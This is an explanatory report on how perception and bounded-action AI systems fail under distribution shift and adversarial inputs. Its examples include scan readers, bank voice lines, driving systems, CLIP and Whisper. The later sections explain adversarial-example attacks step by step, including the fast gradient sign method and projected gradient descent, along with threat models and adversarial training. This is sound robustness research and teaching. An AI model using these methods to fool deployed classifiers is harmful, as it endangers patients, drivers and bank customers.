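# Reliability of AI perception and bounded-action systems on unfamiliar and adversarial inputs

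## What these systems do and how they fail

A perception system is a trained model that turns images, sound or records of behaviour into a label, a score or a description. A bounded-action system chooses, once or many times in a row, from a fixed, limited set of actions, such as approving or blocking a payment, or braking or carrying on. The two are usually combined, with the model's score determining the action. Both are older and narrower than chatbots, but they do much of the work people give to AI. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, that predictive systems of this kind still dominated most industrial applications.

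Three examples illustrate most of what these systems do. A scan reader examines a chest CT image and either flags it for urgent review or leaves it in the ordinary queue. A bank's voice interface processes a caller's speech and chooses whether to read out the balance, freeze the card, start a transfer or connect the caller to a person. A driving system uses cameras, radar and lidar (laser range-finding) to choose, many times a second, how to steer and whether to brake. A system's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes, and is usually a trained network.

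### From sensor to action

In a system that checks chest scans for blood clots, for example, the scanner measures how much X-ray passes through the patient and builds an image. The model gives the image a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means a closer match to scans that its developers had labelled as showing a clot. Someone must set a threshold before the system can use the score. In an example from Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025) in *ESR Essentials*, a guide for European radiologists, a score of 0.6 counts as positive if the threshold is 0.5 and as negative if it is 0.7. The system's action is to move positive scans to the top of a radiologist's list.

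Things can go wrong at every step. If the patient moves, or the hospital's scanner has a coarser resolution than the scanners that produced the training data, the clot may hardly show in the image, and no later step can recover the missing detail. The model may give a low score to a clot that any radiologist would spot. The score may be reasonable but the threshold badly set. A correct flag may go to a list that nobody opens until morning.

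The threshold deserves more suspicion than it gets, because its errors look like the model's errors. Lowering it raises sensitivity, the share of truly positive cases that the system flags, but reduces specificity, the share of truly negative cases that it leaves alone. *A multiview video–text model detects obstructive coronary stenosis*, a paper from October 2026, describes a model that reads X-ray films of the heart's arteries. With the threshold at 0.50, the model caught 51% of the diseased left main arteries, and 68% of its flags there were right. At a much lower threshold, chosen to balance sensitivity against specificity, the same model caught 87% without retraining, but only 32% of its flags were right. The researchers attributed the missed narrowings to the threshold, not to the model's ability to tell diseased arteries from healthy ones.

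The right threshold depends on how the tool is used. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* contrasts a triage tool, which needs near-perfect sensitivity but can have low specificity, with a tool that replaces the second human reader in breast screening, which should match a human on both. Klontzas and colleagues add that hospitals cannot change the threshold in some tools approved for sale in Europe.

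The voice interface follows the same steps but chooses from a longer menu. The microphone picks up traffic noise along with speech. A recogniser turns the sound into words, and may produce "fees on my card" when the caller said "freeze my card". Another model scores each menu item against those words. The system acts on the highest-scoring item, or passes the call to a person if no score clears the threshold. A misheard word causes harm only if it changes which item scores highest.

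A driving system repeats the whole chain many times a second, and in one well-documented crash several links failed in a row. On 18 March 2018 a test car running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she crossed a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the US accident investigators' report on the crash. According to passages of that report quoted by Streetsblog (2019), the system detected her nearly six seconds before impact. But it never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and with each switch it lost its prediction of where she was going. The design made no allowance for people crossing away from crosswalks.

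WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that by 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had classified Herzberg as a bicycle moving into the car's path. It still did not brake. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes a feature that Uber's engineers had named "action suppression", which delayed planned braking for one second so that false alarms would not cause violent manoeuvres, and meanwhile handed control to the human safety driver. The driver braked after the car had hit Herzberg. As with the heart model's threshold, the delay involved a trade-off, with engineers accepting slower responses to real hazards in return for fewer unnecessary emergency stops.

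The Uber car was a prototype, and driving systems have improved a great deal since. Failures at the same stages still appear in the recalls of Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator in May 2026, Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane. The cars perceived the hazard correctly but responded wrongly. NHTSA noted that, as a stopgap, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, which changed where the cars went but not how they responded to water. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars that drove at speed into freeway construction zones. Waymo named possible causes in both perception and action: failing to recognise the zone, and giving too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

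A system that decides repeatedly can also undo a correct decision. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped correctly for a school bus and then set off again while its lights were still flashing. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that on 6 November 2026 the regulator began to examine whether the software fix had worked, because most of the incidents reported to it came after the fix was in place. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that later that month Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Recalls are good evidence of where errors enter but poor evidence of how often they occur, because a recall report describes a defect without giving a rate per mile.

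### What a test score measures

Before release, developers set aside some labelled examples, run the model on them and count its mistakes. The resulting score estimates an average. Write x for an input, y for its correct answer, f(x) for the model's output, and L for a loss that is 1 when the output is wrong and 0 when it is right. The quantity of interest is then

R = E[ L(y, f(x)) ],

where E stands for the average over cases drawn from the joint distribution P(x, y), that is, over inputs and answers in the proportions in which they occur together. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, use this standard definition. The catch is that P is part of it. A test set drawn from one hospital's archive estimates the error rate for that archive. If the clinic down the road has a different distribution, the score is still a perfectly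 good estimate, but of a number that the clinic has no use for.

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) points out that a model can perform arbitrarily badly in use unless something is assumed about how live data differ from the training data. Without such an assumption, learning from the training data is arguably pointless. In the paper's example, a team trains a model to outline brain tumours on high-resolution research scans of mostly older patients, and a hospital then runs it on scans from ordinary scanners, taken of a younger population. The paper also explains that nobody may notice the drop in performance. Live data, unlike test data, do not come with correct answers, so the hospital cannot simply compute the score again. The original test score may also be too high, because developers who check the same test set over many rounds of tuning gradually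 fit the model to it.

### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of a model's training data, P, and the distribution of the data it receives in use, Q. The joint distribution of inputs x and labels y can be factored in two ways, P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y), and each of the usual kinds of shift changes one factor in one of these products and leaves the other unchanged.

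*Covariate shift* changes the distribution of inputs, so Q(x) ≠ P(x), but not the relation between inputs and answers, so Q(y | x) = P(y | x). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime pictures and used at night. A dim figure at the kerb is still a pedestrian, so the correct answers stay the same. The shift reduces accuracy because the model only approximated the relation between picture and answer, and only where it had examples. Castro and colleagues state that there are no guarantees for kinds of variation missing from the training data.

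*Prior probability shift*, called prevalence shift in medicine, is a change in how common each class is (Q(y) ≠ P(y)) without a change in what each class looks like (Q(x | y) = P(x | y)). For example, a system that reads scans might be moved from a referral hospital, where one patient in ten has a clot, to a general clinic, where one in a hundred does, though clots look the same in both places.

*Concept shift* is a change in the relation between input and correct answer, so that Q(y | x) ≠ P(y | x) while Q(x) = P(x). Castro and colleagues describe health centres in one international project that follow slightly different labelling policies or grading scales, so that the same image gets different labels at different centres. Moreno-Torres and colleagues rank this as the hardest of the common shifts. It is hard to detect because the inputs look the same as before, so someone has to label cases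 again to find it.

These definitions are simpler than real cases, where one cause can change several quantities at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues limit covariate shift to problems where the input determines the label (in their example, a card customer's behaviour determines whether there is fraud) and prior probability shift to problems where the label produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms. This restriction is useful because, by Bayes' rule, if a disease becomes rarer but the images typical of sick and healthy patients do not change, both the overall mix of images and the probability of disease given a particular image will change.

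If a deployed scan reader flags twice as many patients this month as last, there may be more disease, or the hospital may have bought a new scanner. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) addresses this problem. The two causes can change a model's outputs in similar ways but need different corrections. Rescaling the scores often handles a change in prevalence but assumes that nothing else has changed, while methods that correct for a new scanner fail when the real change is in prevalence. The paper's method also allows for both changes at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues had set such cases aside as rare and, at the time, impossible to solve. Their claim of rarity has held up less well than their claim of impossibility, because a new site often brings both new machines and new patients.

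### One detector, two base rates

Prevalence shift is the easiest of the three to illustrate with numbers. Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity examines 10,000 cases.

| | 10% of cases positive | 1% of cases positive |
|---|---|---|
| Positive cases | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct alarms (90% of positives) | 900 | 90 |
| Negative cases | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| False alarms (5% of negatives) | 450 | 495 |
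| Share of alarms that are right | 900 / 1,350 = 67% | 90 / 585 = 15% |
| Overall accuracy | 94.5% | 94.95% |

The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct. With sensitivity s, specificity c and base rate b (the share of cases that are positive), it equals sb / [sb + (1 − c)(1 − b)]. When b is small, negative cases outnumber positive ones by so much that false alarms on 5% of the negatives far outnumber correct alarms on 90% of the positives.

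The same model now supports a different decision. An alarm that is right two times in three might justify calling a patient back the same day, but one that is right about one time in seven justifies little more than a second look. Overall accuracy rises slightly even though the alarms are less often right. At the 1% clinic, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate. The calculation also assumes that the 90% and 95% rates stay the same at the general clinic. If that clinic sees earlier, fainter disease, sensitivity will probably fall as well.

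Klontzas and colleagues give the example of a commercial detector for lung clots that appear on scans ordered for other reasons. It is cleared in the United States and Europe, with 94% sensitivity and 95% specificity. When 3% of patients have such a clot, 63% of its alarms are false. Studies submitted for regulatory approval commonly have a prevalence of around 50%, mostly to keep the sample small, and at that prevalence, with the same sensitivity and specificity, about 95% of alarms would be correct. A buyer who reads the approval study and a radiologist who reviews the alarms could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the product, both from correct calculations.

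Some systems can tolerate many false alarms. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis from November 2025, found that 40–50% of alerts for brain bleeds are false among unselected emergency patients. It describes this burden as manageable because an alert only makes a radiologist look sooner at a scan they would have read anyway. That seems fair for a system that reorders a reading queue, but the same reasoning does not apply to emergency braking on a motorway, where a false alarm makes the car brake unnecessarily.

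A change in base rate also changes which decision threshold works best. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, trained networks on 30 medical image tasks and measured them on test sets with equal numbers in each class. Without changing the networks, they then resampled the deployment data until the most common class outnumbered the rarest by up to ten to one. The networks' confidence matched their accuracy less closely, and thresholds tuned on the development data were no longer the best ones. The F1 score, a common summary of performance between 0 and 1, differed by as much as 0.46 from its development value when the team left the networks' scores uncorrected.

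In the same study, the team recalibrated the scores by re-fitting them after weighting each class by its expected frequency in use divided by its frequency in the development data. This cut the average penalty assigned to the decisions by 25%, and it needed only an estimate of the new frequencies, with no newly labelled images. The method relies on clots, polyps or tumours looking the same in the development data and in use, which the experiment guaranteed by design but a real hospital does not. Of 53 papers that had worked with the same datasets since 2020, only one mentioned recalibration.

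### Bad luck and opponents

The shifts above happen without anyone intending them, as when night falls, a hospital replaces a scanner, or a disease becomes rarer. An adversarial input is one that someone has chosen or altered to cause an error. Vassilev and colleagues make the same distinction and leave ordinary inaccuracy out of their catalogue of attacks. Moreno-Torres and colleagues write that an adversary "warps" the test data and can cause any kind of shift.

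This calls for a different measure of reliability. The average R from earlier weights each mistake by how often its input turns up. An opponent does not sample inputs at the natural rate. If A(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the opponent could submit, the worst-case error is

R_worst = E[ max L(y, f(x′)) over all x′ in A(x) ],

so a case counts as a failure if even one version in the set fools the model. Suppose the bank's voice interface mishandles one utterance in 100,000. Over a million ordinary calls that makes ten mistakes, which a call centre would be delighted with. But a thief who finds one sound that reliably triggers a transfer can play it every day. Being rare protects a flaw from accident and does nothing against somebody who is looking for it.

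Neither measure can replace the other. A system can have a low average error and a very high worst-case error, as the thief example shows. A low worst-case error does limit the average error on the same kind of data, because the set of versions normally includes the unaltered input. But it does not limit the error on inputs outside that set, so a driving system that withstands every small change to the pixels of daytime pictures may still fail in fog.

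The result depends on what A(x) contains. If it has no restrictions, an attacker can swap in another patient's scan and defeat any scan reader, including a radiologist. A *threat model* restricts A(x) by stating what an attacker knows, may change and wants to achieve. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks along these lines. The attacker may want to force wrong outputs, put the service out of action or extract private information. The attacker may be able to tamper with training data, alter inputs once the system is running, or only send queries and read the replies. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its training data and any defences, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing more than an ordinary user could find out, and gray-box attackers fall somewhere between. Few real criminals have white-box knowledge, but testers assume it to see how a system performs against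 the worst adversary.

Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers target audio systems as well as those that handle images, text and video. A threat model for the voice interface might describe an attacker who wants a transfer to go through, has a minute of the customer's recorded speech, can play any sound down an ordinary phone line, gets three calls a day, and cannot inspect the model. A system that resists this attacker may fail against one who gets three thousand calls. A vendor's claim that a product is "robust" can't be tested unless it specifies the attacker and what access the attacker has.

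People who accept this still disagree about when to trust a system. Some want training data so broad that few inputs in use will be unfamiliar. Others trust only a system that has withstood attacks by a determined attacker who knows how it works. A more demanding group wants a mathematical proof that no input in a defined set can change the output or break a stated rule. Many engineers and regulators would accept a good record within stated operating conditions, provided the system stays within them.

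## The case that broad training data brings reliability

Advocates of broad training data attribute most failures on unfamiliar inputs to gaps in the training set. They would say that a model that misses a pedestrian at night had too few night pictures to learn from. Covariate shift changes the inputs but not the correct answers, so a model trained on a wide enough range of pictures should keep answering correctly. Training on pictures of foreign road signs, and on pictures taken at night, in fog or with cheap cameras, makes those conditions familiar. Larger models matter on this view because a small one may not have room for so much variety.

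Advocates of broad training data claim that developers can get enough coverage by collecting data very widely, without guessing in advance which conditions will matter, and that this works better than any cleverer training method found so far. This goes further than saying that a model with examples of everything would do well, which is close to a truism. The claim is mostly about covariate shift. A model that reads scans can't learn from more varied images how common clots are at a new clinic, or which of two hospitals is right about how to grade a tumour.

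### Accuracy on the line

Much of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes that was for years the standard test of image recognition. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. One condition was ImageNetV2, a new set of test photographs that some of the same researchers had earlier helped gather by copying the original procedure. All 78 models without special training for robustness did worse on the new set, though people do about equally well on both.

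The losses were surprisingly regular. The 78 models lay almost exactly on a straight line when plotted on suitably rescaled axes, so a model's score on the old test closely predicted its score on the new one. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues looked for the same pattern elsewhere, using more than 3,000 trained models. They found it in satellite images from later years and, more loosely, in wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. On benchmarks of small images, older methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as deep networks. Training a model for longer, or on a larger random sample of the same data, moved it up the line but not above it.

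A model that scores better on the ordinary test usually scores better under distribution shift too, so a buyer choosing between two models can often go by the ordinary test. But models still score lower under shift than on the ordinary test, and training on more of the same data does not change that.

Miller and colleagues offer a toy model of where such a line could come from. Two classes of points form round clouds in a space of d dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by α, multiplies their spread by γ, and also pushes the centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier, with accuracy acc₁ before the shift and acc₂ after it,

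Φ⁻¹(acc₂) ≈ (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc₁),

where Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, does the stretching of the axes. The error in this approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. In a space with many dimensions, a random push is nearly at right angles to whatever direction the classifier relies on, so it hardly matters which classifier is in use. The result holds only if the push is independent of the classifier. Training data from elsewhere that carry information about the push can put a model above the line.

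The pattern breaks down in some settings, including medicine. Miller and colleagues tested models on breast-cancer tissue slides from a hospital that was absent from the training data. Models that scored 95% on slides from the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on slides from the new one. A hospital choosing a model would therefore learn very little from the usual test score. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even reverse the relationship, so that models with better ordinary scores do worse under shift. This complicates the case for broad training data, since that data is usually scraped from the web, where noise is common.

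### Effective robustness

If better models do better everywhere, a high score on a shifted test set says nothing special about how a model was trained. Taori and colleagues therefore proposed *effective robustness*, which is accuracy above the fitted line:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the original test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test set, and β(x) is the accuracy on the shifted set that the line predicts for a model with accuracy x on the original. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) gives the line as logit β(x) = w·logit(x) + b, where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)) and w and b are fitted to ordinary models.

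Most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, so a model that scores 75% on ImageNet should score about 63% on ImageNetV2. OpenAI's CLIP loses only about 6 points. A CLIP model that scores 75% on ImageNet would therefore score about 69% on ImageNetV2, and its effective robustness is 69 − 63 = 6 points. The 12-point and 6-point losses are rounded figures from Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

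Suppose an ordinary model improves from 75% to 85% on ImageNet. If the slope w is 1 (chosen to simplify the arithmetic), b is −0.57 and the line predicts 76% on ImageNetV2. A model that scores exactly 76% has gained 13 points under shift, but its effective robustness is still zero.

A model can raise its effective robustness, ρ, by becoming less accurate. Taori and colleagues found that models trained to resist tiny pixel changes averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on a test of neighbouring video frames, but this training made one common type of network an average of 8.5 points less accurate on those frames. The team therefore also asked for *relative robustness*, the change in shifted accuracy that a training method brings.

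By these standards, the field had made little progress by 2020. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. In the best case, it cut the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. Quantity alone did not explain the gains, since one network trained on 300 million images, some 300 times the usual amount, showed no effective robustness (ρ = −0.23 points).

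### What lifted CLIP above the line

CLIP gave this view its best result in vision the following year. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images from the web to match each image to the text that had accompanied it. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a banana", and the model picks the caption that fits best. Researchers call this use "zero-shot" because it needs no training on ImageNet's labelled examples. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that zero-shot CLIP shrank the accuracy gap between ImageNet and seven shifted test sets by up to 75%.

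The researchers then fitted a classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training set. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, which they equated to about three years of progress in the field. Average accuracy under distribution shift fell slightly, so nearly all of the improvement was specific to ImageNet.

CLIP also did badly on MNIST, a very easy test set of handwritten digits. It classified only 88% of them correctly, fewer than plain logistic regression on the raw pixels. A search of CLIP's training data found almost no similar images, so defenders of broad data can fairly blame a gap in the training set. CLIP's developers drew the more pessimistic conclusion that it does little to solve the underlying problem of brittle generalisation, and the result is consistent with both interpretations.

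CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once, so its success alone did not show that varied data was the cause. Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes: the size of the training set, its distribution, language during training, language in the captions at test time, and the contrastive training objective, which matches images with text. For the key experiment, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the images with this text, as CLIP was trained, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. Both models fell on roughly the same line relating standard accuracy to accuracy on shifted images, so training with language had not improved robustness, and neither came near the robustness of OpenAI's model.

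They then reversed the test, using 15 million captioned Flickr photographs already known to make CLIP-style models more robust. They trained a model on the images alone, then attached class labels by searching the captions for class names. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet, against 37.9% for a CLIP model trained on the full captions, with similar effective robustness. Neither changing the wording of the test captions nor using contrastive objectives on ImageNet improved robustness. To rule out dataset size, they relied on the earlier finding that models trained on random subsets of a training set stay on the same line, which left the training distribution as the remaining explanation.

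This is good experimental work and the strongest evidence for the view. Its weakness is its small scale. The four models in these two comparisons scored between 31% and 49% on ImageNet, against about 76% for OpenAI's best. Fang and colleagues showed that swapping one collection of images for another moved models off the line. Variety is the natural explanation, but they did not measure it directly. The 2022 paper *Caption supervision enables robust learners* disputes their conclusion about language.

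Shi and colleagues raise a deeper problem, which is that the answer depends on which test set counts as the original. Measured against ImageNet, models trained on the Flickr photographs look more robust than models trained on ImageNet. Measured against a test set drawn from the Flickr photographs, the ranking flips. So the team fitted a plane instead of a line, predicting shifted accuracy from both scores together. For models trained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, average effective robustness fell from 5.96 points to zero. (OpenAI's training data are private, so nobody outside the company can run the same check on the original CLIP.)

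That result is evidence against the idea that broad data teach a model a general ability to handle unfamiliar inputs, but not against the claim that models do well on the kinds of input their training covered. The second claim is all a buyer strictly needs, provided the training covered the kinds of input the system will encounter.

### The parallel case in speech

In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's Whisper model on 680,000 hours of internet audio and the transcripts that came with it. The largest comparable collection of carefully transcribed speech had about 5,000 hours. The team filtered out transcripts that looked machine-made, used an existing network design, and did not tune the model to any benchmark.

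"Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision" compares Whisper with wav2vec 2.0, a model tuned to LibriSpeech, a standard benchmark of clear read speech. The usual measure is word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words actually spoken. Both models scored 2.7% on LibriSpeech's clean test. Across 13 other test sets, wav2vec 2.0 averaged 29.3% and Whisper 12.8%. On Switchboard, a set of telephone conversations and the closest of these tests to a bank's voice line, the figures were 28.3% and 13.8%, a difference that a bank choosing by LibriSpeech score would have missed.

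Model size does not explain the difference. The smallest Whisper, with 39 million parameters, did much worse than the best LibriSpeech-trained model on LibriSpeech but roughly matched it on other test sets. The comparison slightly favours Whisper, as its team warns, because they used Whisper's output to develop the software that standardises spelling and punctuation before scoring. An average over test sets also hides differences between groups of speakers.

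The same team retrained a medium-sized Whisper on fractions of the data:

| Hours of training audio | Word error rate, English | Word error rate, multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% | 92.4% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% | 56.6% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% | 36.4% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% | 29.2% |

The last increase multiplied the training data by 12.5 but reduced English error by one point. Radford and colleagues suggest that English was nearing human accuracy, or that the model had not trained long enough to benefit from all the data. Other languages, with far less audio each, had more to gain. Across languages, error roughly halved for every sixteenfold increase in that language's training data. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a survey, still concludes that scale and variety can substitute for careful curation.

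Curation still matters. Whisper's training set appeared to hold 9,000 hours of Welsh speech with English translations, more than it had for French, yet the model translated Welsh badly. Most of the "Welsh" was English audio that a language detector had mislabeled.

### Newer tests and what would count against the view

The view has become harder to test as training sets have grown, because web-scale data already contain the blur and noise used in older shifted test sets. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore invented six distortions for *LAION-C* that should rarely occur online, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or slicing it into bent vertical strips. They tested 58 vision models and 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds. The best models matched or beat the best people on most of the distortions, but people still did better on the most severe vertical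 strips. Only a few years earlier, people had easily beaten models on tests of this kind.

This is the best recent evidence that broad training helps on inputs it doesn't directly cover, although the objects were familiar ones from ImageNet and only the distortions were new. Li and colleagues also trained one large model on examples of the distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on mosaics and from 51% to 94% on vertical strips, while its accuracy on undistorted images fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. These results fit the view that such failures come from gaps in the training data, which can be filled with little loss of accuracy elsewhere.

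*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against this view. The team applied nine kinds of everyday edit, including JPEG compression and brightness changes, to images fed to six large vision models from OpenAI and Meta. The edits changed the models' internal descriptions of the images enough for the team to call the models generally non-robust, and accuracy fell on tasks that used those descriptions. Web images are full of JPEG compression, so a shortage of examples is a poor explanation for failures on compressed images. Further training improved robustness, which suggests that the remedy may lie in how a model is trained as well as in its training data.

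Rephotographing a picture is another ordinary change. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, tested 44 image classifiers on ImageNet pictures recaptured from screens and paper prints. When they grouped the capture conditions by average accuracy, the lowest group averaged below 20%. That average combines broadly and narrowly trained models, so it can't show whether broad training data improves reliability. The case for broad data would be much weaker if the broadly trained models did no better than the others, or if adding recaptured pictures to their training didn't help.

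The evidence for a linear relation between accuracy on ordinary and shifted data does not carry over to adversarial inputs. In Miller and colleagues' toy model, that relation depends on the shift being independent of the classifier. When an adversary who knows the classifier chooses the direction of the shift, the relation can break down, and two models with the same test accuracy can have very different accuracy under attack.

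## The case for judging a system by its worst case

When someone gains from a system's errors, security engineers judge the system by its worst-case error, R_worst, and pay little attention to the average. They assume a white-box attacker because secrets leak and a patient attacker can learn a lot from trial and error. They therefore place little value on a defence that works only against attackers who don't know about it.

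The usual measure is *robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within a stated threat model. This figure is only an upper bound, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), because someone may later find a stronger attack.

Most of the research deals with image classifiers and with what the 2025 NIST taxonomy calls evasion, which means altering the inputs to a finished model. (Tampering with the training data is poisoning.)

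### The discovery of adversarial examples

In 2013 most researchers would have expected a network that recognised a photograph to recognise any other photograph that looked identical to it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested this by searching for the smallest change r that would make a network f give an image x a wrong label l of their choosing:

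minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m.

Here ‖r‖₂ is the overall size of the change, and the last condition keeps each of the m pixel values within its valid range. Solving this exactly is hard, so the team used a standard optimiser to look for a small change that also made the wrong label likely. This worked for every network and image they tried. In one set of photographs, changes that a person could hardly see made AlexNet, a leading network of the time, label every picture an ostrich.

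Random noise did far less damage than adversarial changes. A classifier still got 51% of handwritten digits right even when heavy noise made them almost unreadable. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

The altered images also fooled networks they were not made for. Images built to fool one small digit-reading network fooled a second, differently sized one 20.3% of the time, while larger random noise never did. Some images fooled networks trained on entirely separate data. Keeping a model private therefore does not reliably protect it, because an attacker can train a substitute, make images that fool it, and try them on the real system.

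### How small changes add up

Early guesses blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued almost the opposite, that the networks are too linear. Take a model that scores an image by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results, w·x. An attacker who may change each input by at most ε does best to add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract it wherever the weight is negative. Every change then pushes the score the same way:

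w·(x + η) = w·x + εmn, with η = ε·sign(w),

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign.

A greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs. Suppose the mean absolute weight is 0.02 and the attacker may change each input by 0.01, which is about two and a half of the 255 steps between black and white. Changing one pixel shifts the score by 0.0002 on average, but changing all 10,000 together shifts it by 0.01 × 0.02 × 10,000 = 2. If the model turns scores into probabilities with the usual logistic curve, a shift from −1 to +1 raises the probability from 27% to 73% and reverses the decision.

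Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.02, they typically shift the score by 0.01 × 0.02 × √10,000 = 0.02, a hundredth as much as an attacker's changes would. This fits what Szegedy and colleagues saw with noise. An attacker can also shift the score further on larger images, provided the weights stay the same size, because the limit on each pixel stays the same as pixels are added.

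Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues noted that designers deliberately build them to behave in fairly linear ways, because this makes them easier to train. So a cheap attack on a linear model ought to work on a deep network too. Their *fast gradient sign method* has three steps:

1. Run the image x through the network and compute the loss L(θ, x, y), where θ stands for the network's weights and y for the correct label.
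2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, which gives how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became brighter. Training uses the same calculus to adjust the weights. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture.
3. Keep only the sign of each gradient and move every pixel by ε in that direction, so that x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL).

On handwritten digits, with a fairly large ε of 0.25, this single step made a network misclassify 89.4% of images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People could still read the digits easily.

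### Training against an attacker

The obvious remedy is *adversarial training*, which means attacking the training images and teaching the network to label the altered images correctly. The attacks have to be regenerated as the network changes. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried this, the error rate under their one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Networks trained on images with random noise of the same maximum size still misclassified 86% to 90% of the attacked images. This weakens the case for relying on broad training data, because ordinary variety, however much of it a developer collects, rarely includes the particular combinations of changes that an attacker looks for. More recently, *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports that a tenfold increase in training data cut attackers' success rate by only about 3.2% on average, compared with about 13.4% for a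 tenfold increase in model size.

A network trained against a one-step attack can learn to resist only that attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) gives an example on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A network trained on one-step attacks of up to 8/255 per colour value classified 84.89% of unaltered test images correctly, but scored 0.00% under a stronger attack with the same limit. With a limit of 4/255, the same training method held up, at 61.58%, so success at the smaller limit could easily mislead a developer about the larger one.

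Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used a stronger attack, *projected gradient descent*. It starts from a random point within the allowed limit and takes many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

The step size α is smaller than ε, and Π moves any pixel that goes beyond the limit back to it. Because the attack recomputes the gradient at each step, it can follow curves in the loss that a single large step would miss.

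The paper then treats training as a contest between the two sides:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

S is the set of allowed changes. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the change δ that raises the loss most, and the defender solves the outer minimum by finding weights that keep even that loss low. This is the same as R_worst, except that a smooth loss replaces the count of errors so that the network can learn from it. In practice, the developer attacks a batch of images using the current weights, adjusts the weights to do better on the attacked images, and repeats. The attacks make training slow. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that each training step takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one when the attack takes ten steps.

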